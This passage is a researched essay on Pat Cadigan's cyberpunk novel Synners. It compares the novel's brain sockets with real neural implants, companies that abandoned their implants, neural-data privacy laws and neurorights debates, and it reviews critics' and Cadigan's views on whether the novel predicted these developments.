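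A commercial implant that produces pleasure is more plausible than one that delivers finished experiences. The main obstacles to a real feel-good mill are the risks of surgery and the doctors and regulators who control access to it. Headbands and earbuds face fewer obstacles. UNESCO's Recommendation asks governments to guard against consumer devices that exploit the dopamine reward system, and to protect children from compulsive use of games that respond to brain signals.

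Addiction involves carrying on in spite of serious harm while the rest of life shrinks, as it did for Portenoy's patient, so using an implant all day isn't enough to make someone an addict. Casey Harrell depends on his speech implant because it gives him back conversation and work. One BCI user whom Zhao and Lin quote remembers the second day of training as the point when a robotic arm "became my arm". Taking the arm away would be a loss to her, but that alone doesn't suggest a compulsion.

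In *Synners*, the same hardware affects Gina and Mark differently. Gina comes to need her sockets for her work but still wants her life outside the machine, whereas Mark gives up his life outside it.

### Corporate control

Diversifications has bought the patent on a medical technology and needs as many people as possible to plug in for entertainment. The best-documented harm from real implant companies has come from firms that stopped supporting their products.

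Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people crude vision made up of light and dark patches. More than 350 people worldwide received one. The company began phasing it out in 2019 and then nearly ran out of money, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which summarises an investigation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Science Friday reports that Barbara Campbell had used her implant for four years when it failed in a New York subway station. She was changing trains and about to go down some stairs when she heard three beeps and lost what vision she had.

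NeuroVista ran a trial in Australia of an implant that warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely, so that they could take medication in time. When the company ran out of money, the participants had to give up implants that still worked. One of them, Rita Leggett, is called Patient R in the ethics literature but has since spoken publicly under her own name. Zhao and Lin quote her description of the device as "a part of me" that nothing could replace. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* mentions a trial that removed implants for lack of funds, even though participants were willing to take out second mortgages to keep them.

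Bankruptcy is only one way this can happen. *The ethics of explantation* discusses a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression in which people who had improved could keep the implant only if they or a donor paid. The trial covered removal or a rechargeable battery, which is more than most sponsors cover. Insurers can refuse to pay for maintenance because a device is still experimental, as *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* points out, and the manufacturer may stop making the parts. The bioethicist Joseph Fins has proposed a principle of "non-abandonment", which would require investigators and sponsors to provide and pay for participants' continuing care. Under this principle, people in the depression trial wouldn't have to pay to keep their implants, but it wouldn't have done much for Leggett unless NeuroVista had set the money aside before it failed.

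Diversifications is rich and wants its customers connected, so it is a poor model for the companies behind Campbell's and Leggett's implants. But its customers, like Campbell and Leggett, have hardware inside their heads that they can't maintain without an outside organisation. Sam is better off with her insulin-pump computer because she doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using it.

The novel also anticipates a dispute about brain data. Keely's troubles begin with a brain scan in a company's files, and a synner's recordings are taken directly from the nervous system. In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete the brain data its headset had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment.

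In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, Montana followed in 2025, and Connecticut's version took effect in July 2026. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California's has no such condition and includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, but it excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of data. UNESCO's Recommendation is broader than either because it also covers eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance when someone uses them to infer a mental state.

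*Synners* takes place in Los Angeles, and California's privacy law, unlike Colorado's, applies to employees, so Gabe could ask Diversifications what it had recorded from him and limit some uses of that data. But a privacy law wouldn't stop the company from making sockets a condition of his job, or require a company like Second Sight to keep repairing its implants.

Some ethicists want protection that goes beyond data. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four "neurorights": cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz objects that these are "not conceptually necessary", since the existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats. The new terms can also be vague. Farahany describes a woman with severe depression whose implant detects and interrupts the brain activity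 that accompanies her worst symptoms. She now has a normal range of emotions. This is a large break in psychological continuity, but she is glad of it, so the right would have to depend on whether she agreed to the change.

Defenders of neurorights can cite Leggett's case. The right to bodily integrity protects her from surgery without her consent, but it offers little protection against losing an ability that had become part of how she lived. Ienca and Guido Cassinadri argue that removing her implant violated her mental integrity and psychological continuity. Zhao and Lin think the label matters less than whether the law recognises this kind of loss, and they note that Chinese scholars are trying to fit it into existing civil law. Bublitz's objection is strong in Gabe's case, because no new right is needed to see what is wrong with surgery under threat of dismissal. It is weaker in Leggett's,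 although a new right wouldn't have covered the cost of her implant either.

### Gabe, Gina and the original sin

Gabe and Gina argue about regulation at the end of *Synners*. Gabe has moved to a small village after the end of the spike, and when Sam and Gina find him, he is shocked to hear that nobody has banned the sockets. He says that only "appropriate technology" should exist. Gina argues that "every technology has its original sin" and that "we still got to live with what we made." She says all appropriate technology hurt somebody, and her examples include nuclear fission, the Ford assembly line, the airplane and fire.

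Gabe has good reasons for wanting a ban. His employer, Diversifications, forced the sockets on him, and they nearly killed him. Since then, the authorities have been forcing other survivors with sockets back into the network to repair it. Gina doesn't dispute any of that or defend Diversifications. She tells him that surgeons have stopped doing the procedure only until "they get the safeguards done right". She seems to be predicting its return more than endorsing it.

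In *Resilient Cyborgs*, María Ferrández-Sanmiguel sides with Gina. She reads the novel as rejecting both Mark's hope of escaping pain through technology and Gabe's wish to get away from it. She thinks the novel favours people who take over a machine built to exploit them and use it for their own ends, as Gina does with her sockets and Sam with her pump. She also cites the critic Laura Cherniak, who calls Gabe's ban "another Garden trope", meaning a wish to return to a time before the fall.

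Gina's comparison with fire leaves out ownership. Nobody holds a patent on fire, and people who depend on it don't lose it when a company closes. Her "we" also includes herself among those responsible, though she never wanted the sockets and had no part in designing them.

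## Who calls Cadigan a forerunner, and what she says

Critics have called *Synners* prescient since at least 2003, but few mean that Cadigan foresaw brain implants, which would be the easiest claim to check. Some credit her with foreseeing how companies would use technology, and others say only that the novel's world has come to feel familiar.

### Devices, business and familiarity

Lisa Tuttle comes closest to a plain prediction. In her introduction to the 2011 reissue, quoted in *Resilient Cyborgs*, she advises people to read the book "now, before it happens". "It" could be the sockets, the virus or the corporate takeover of entertainment, and Tuttle had no need to be exact because she was recommending a novel. Fifteen years later, sockets like the novel's are still not for sale. María Ferrández-Sanmiguel repeats the advice in her conclusion and adds that *Synners* feels less like science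 fiction than it must have in 1991, but she cites no research on implants to support this.

Luke Robert Mason also makes a claim about hardware, in his case virtual reality. When he introduced Cadigan to a live audience in his *Visions of the Future w/ Pat Cadigan*, he said she was exploring immersive worlds "long before our modern madness for the metaverse".

In 2003 the novelist Gwyneth Jones included *Synners* in a Guardian list of ten science fiction books by women and called it prescient about the "unholy marriage between digital technology and the profit motive". Tanya Brown quotes this in *Pat Cadigan*, a Strange Horizons retrospective from about 2011. Neuralink didn't exist in 2003, so Jones presumably had the internet in mind. Because her point was about business, it could be right even if brain sockets never arrive.

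Imaginary Instruments' commentary on the novel calls music a "Trojan horse" in *Synners*, because people who want better rock videos let a dangerous technology into their heads without thinking much about it. Real implants have gone mostly to patients in medical trials, not to people seeking entertainment. But the novel's implants are also used for therapy before entertainment, so real implants may only be at the first stage.

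Brown mostly reports a feeling of recognition. She finds the book "unnervingly well-observed" for something published when virtual reality was still confined to laboratories and few people used computers for leisure. She recognises the noise, the flood of information and the weakening boundary between bodies and machines. Only the weakening boundary has much to do with implants, and she doesn't compare the book's sockets with a real implant.

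The familiarity of *Synners* is weak evidence of foresight because readers tend to remember what a novel got right and forget what it got wrong. The book got plenty right, including surveillance cameras over permanently jammed Los Angeles avenues and a network that carries food porn and disaster porn alongside pornography. But its characters also store information in tattoos on their skin and consider rock videos important enough to justify brain surgery.

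The SF Encyclopedia is more cautious, saying that Cadigan's work may "increasingly seem to have been prescient", partly because of the sense of entrapment it conveys. It treats *Synners* as an early story about diseases that cross between computers and people. Journalists' most common title for her is "queen of cyberpunk", which Marianne Brace used in the Guardian in 1994. It describes Cadigan's standing among writers and makes no claim about prediction.

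### Gibson gets the credit

Few texts mention both Cadigan and Neuralink. One that does is *Cyberpunk's not dead* (Yadav, 2023), a doctoral-length study of William Gibson, the author of *Neuromancer* (1984). Yadav points to Neuralink as a sign that cyberpunk still matters. Yadav also lists Cadigan with Gibson, Neal Stephenson and Lewis Shiner as writers who used brain-machine interfaces, virtual worlds and corporate control to imagine a dystopian future, but does not connect her specifically to Neuralink.

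Writers who look for Neuralink's literary precursors usually name only Gibson. Gözen, in *On the Entanglement of Contemporary Future Imaginaries*, argues that the vocabulary around Neuralink comes from his fiction and from the French media theorist Jean Baudrillard. The two main examples are the words "interface" and "matrix". Gibson's story "Burning Chrome" (1982) describes its hackers as "interfaced" with a computer, and *Neuromancer* calls its shared virtual space the matrix. In 2020 Musk promised that a Neuralink demonstration of neurons firing in real time would show "the matrix in the matrix". Gözen also lists coverage of the company in the New York Times, the Irish Times and a robotics trade journal that refers to Gibson's fiction. Cadigan doesn't appear in the argument.

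The evidence of borrowing is better for "matrix" than for "interface". By Gözen's own account, the computer scientist Jacques Vidal was using "brain-machine interface" in 1973, nine years before "Burning Chrome", so Neuralink could have taken the term directly from engineering. Musk's joke may owe more to the *Matrix* films than to Gibson. Either way, using a borrowed word in a presentation doesn't show that Neuralink borrowed a design.

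A clearer example of influence comes from Japan. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* describes JackIn, a system that lets a user share a remote viewpoint. Cyberpunk influenced Jun Rekimoto, a researcher at Sony and the University of Tokyo, in his work on the system, and its name comes from a phrase in *Neuromancer*. Nobody seems to have named a device after anything in Cadigan's fiction.

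This is a little odd, because Cadigan's hardware is closer to Neuralink's. Gibson's hero, Case, connects through electrodes on a headband, while a customer in *Synners* needs surgery. But Gibson had other advantages. He coined "cyberspace", which entered the dictionary. Prominent theorists such as Fredric Jameson and Douglas Kellner wrote about him in the 1990s, which brought him readers well outside science fiction. According to Strange Horizons, most of Cadigan's novels had been out of print for years by the 2011 reissue. Sexism may also have played a part. The critic Karen Cadora called cyberpunk "very much a boy's club", and Cadigan told Mason about a man who announced online in 1995 that women couldn't write science fiction and accused her, in cruder terms, of riding on Gibson.

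Mike Jay, the historian of wireheads, suggests a looser connection. He told Nautilus that whenever he mentions his book, people answer, "Oh, Neuralink." He separates the company's work, making medical devices for a fairly small number of severely disabled people, from Musk's "sales pitch" about superintelligence and uploaded minds. Jay traces the current mixture of ideas to the cyberpunk fiction of the 1980s and 1990s. Cadigan's first two novels are part of that fiction, and Visual Mark uploads his mind, but many other writers contributed to the same ideas. Her known contacts outside publishing were also mostly with people who studied culture. In 1994 she spoke at a London conference on the body in virtual worlds, at the first Virtual Futures conference at the University of Warwick, and at a meeting on women in cyberspace at MIT.

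### Scholarly readings

Academic critics have written about *Synners* since the mid-1990s, mainly on what it implies about having a body. Anne Balsamo, in *Technologies of the Gendered Body* (1996), concentrates on information. She calls the novel's characters "Homo datum", its own phrase for Mark after he becomes data, because they can't disconnect from the information economy. She reads the book as expressing a widespread anxiety about having more information than anyone can absorb or trust, and links it to Baudrillard's remark that the world contains more and more information and less and less meaning. The plot fits her reading, since the hackers describe themselves as "incurably informed" and Keely ruins his life by finding a file.

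Sherryl Vint's *Bodies of Tomorrow* (2007) is about the wish to escape the body. Like Gibson's Case, Mark thinks of his body as a prison and feels fully alive only in cyberspace. Vint reads the spike, which began as his stroke, as the "inexorable return of the repressed body" because Mark has tried to leave his physical self behind and its fatal injury follows him into the network. She concludes that Cadigan is attacking the romantic idea that leaving the body is possible or even desirable. Her argument depends on the stroke coming from Mark's body, but not on whether a stroke could really travel down a wire.

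*Resilient Cyborgs* builds on Vint's reading with ideas from trauma studies. Ferrández-Sanmiguel compares the spike's attack to the way traumatic memories intrude. She also applies the psychologist Maria Root's term "insidious trauma", meaning the damage done by everyday oppression rather than a single event, to life under Diversifications and the other corporations. Mark's motto is "the brain feels no pain". Brain tissue has no pain receptors, but Ferrández-Sanmiguel points out that a mind without a body might still suffer.

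Her answer to all this is resilience, a word that came into psychology from engineering, where it describes a material that can absorb damage without failing or permanently deforming. Gina is her best example. After the fight with the spike, Gina lets Markt copy her consciousness and merge with the copy, and then she goes back to her body, so one version of her stays with Mark while the other is free to live her own life.

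Glenn (2019) takes a bleaker view in *Diamond Age 75 (26)*, an entry in a list of the best science fiction novels of 1984 to 2003, saying that the technology masters all three main characters. That is fair to Mark, and to Gabe for most of the book, but it is harder to accept for Gina, who ends up using the sockets on her own terms.

These critics disagree about how much freedom the characters have, and they settle such questions by quoting the novel and other theorists. None of their readings depends on whether the sockets could work. Vint's account of the spike would be equally persuasive if nobody had ever put an electrode into a human brain. Citing her or Balsamo as evidence that Cadigan predicted BCIs would attribute to them an argument their readings don't need.

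*Mindplayers* has drawn harsher criticism from the SF Encyclopedia, which says the novel treats the mind "in simplistic fashion", as a series of inner dramas that a healer can enter with the right tools. The entry calls Zelazny's earlier treatment far more intense and says that Cadigan's "can-do" attitude added no sophistication twenty years later. The complaint is literary, but it also weakens any case for the novel as a technical forecast, because mindplay only works if thoughts and memories take the form of scenes that a visitor can enter.

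### Cadigan on prediction

Cadigan usually answers questions about prophecy with a joke. She told Mason's audience at the Science Museum in London in 2022 that cyberpunk authors never promised anyone flying cars or holidays on the moon: "We promised you technological dystopia. How do you like it so far?" In 2016 she had said almost the same in Locus' *Pat Cadigan*, where she also told first-time readers of *Synners* that there is "not as much science fiction in it as there used to be". She concedes that *Mindplayers* does have flying cars, which she puts down to having been a young writer. She kept them in a later novel with the same setting for sentimental reasons.

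Cadigan doesn't think fiction brought the dystopia about. When Mason asked whether science fiction writers should worry about self-fulfilling prophecies, she replied, "Not guilty, man. Not guilty." If writers had that kind of power, she said, they would start by getting themselves better advances. Fiction could still have smaller effects, such as an engineer borrowing a name from a novel.

Cadigan says that in writing *Synners* she was trying to work out what the future would look like if people carried on "with the mindset that we had at present". This is a kind of conditional forecast, based on people's attitudes. It supports Jones's praise for the novel's understanding of profit more than it supports reading the novel as a blueprint. Cadigan also told Eby in *The Queen of Cyberpunk*, an interview for the digital art organisation Rhizome, that she had made up most of the technology in her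 early fiction herself.

Cadigan did care about getting the science right. While she was writing *Mindplayers*, researchers found a way to let sleepers know they were dreaming without waking them, so that they could have a lucid dream. Her draft said this couldn't be done. She worried that knowledgeable readers would think she hadn't done her homework, so she quickly changed it. Luckily, not much of the plot depended on it.

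Eby offered Cadigan a more flattering comparison, describing the sockets as "direct-to-brain interfaces" and asking whether synners, whose imaginings a corporation sells, resemble internet users, whose searches and likes give Google and Facebook data. Cadigan had never heard Eby's term for this, "data extractivism", and thought it sounded like "an over-dressed term for something we've always done". She said that record shops used to recommend albums based on what other listeners liked and that companies have always studied what people buy, but "there's just more data these days."

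The comparison is loose, since a synner makes a finished work on purpose while a search engine collects what its users leave behind. But Cadigan's reply leaves out a real change, since a record shop could recommend an album without keeping a file on everyone who came in. She is aware of this change. In Locus, she complained that loyalty cards track people's purchases and said that "we've given up a lot of privacy for the sake of convenience". She seems to think the loss of privacy is serious but the theory about it is overblown.

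In Christopher's *Pat Cadigan*, Cadigan was asked whether readers still need cyberpunk's scepticism or already live in the world it predicted. "Damned if I know," she said. She started *Synners* in 1988, finished it in 1990 and wouldn't write it now, because both she and the world are thirty years older. She calls herself an "end-user", someone who doesn't build machines or write code and always gets the faulty monitor. She describes her subject as "how to cope in a world full of faulty equipment and unintended consequences". Jerry's unfinished madcap and the sockets that cause strokes both fit that description.

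Cadigan doesn't mention Neuralink or medical implants to Mason, Eby or Christopher. The notes to Plutopia News Network's podcast episode *Pat Cadigan* list cyberpunk, artificial intelligence and her novelisations as the topics. According to the notes to another Plutopia episode, she discussed how cyberpunk had become real through corporate control and surveillance. Those notes also link to Andrea Matwyshyn's research on the "Internet of Bodies", a term for networked devices worn on or placed inside the body, so implants may have come up, but the notes don't attribute any opinion on them to Cadigan.
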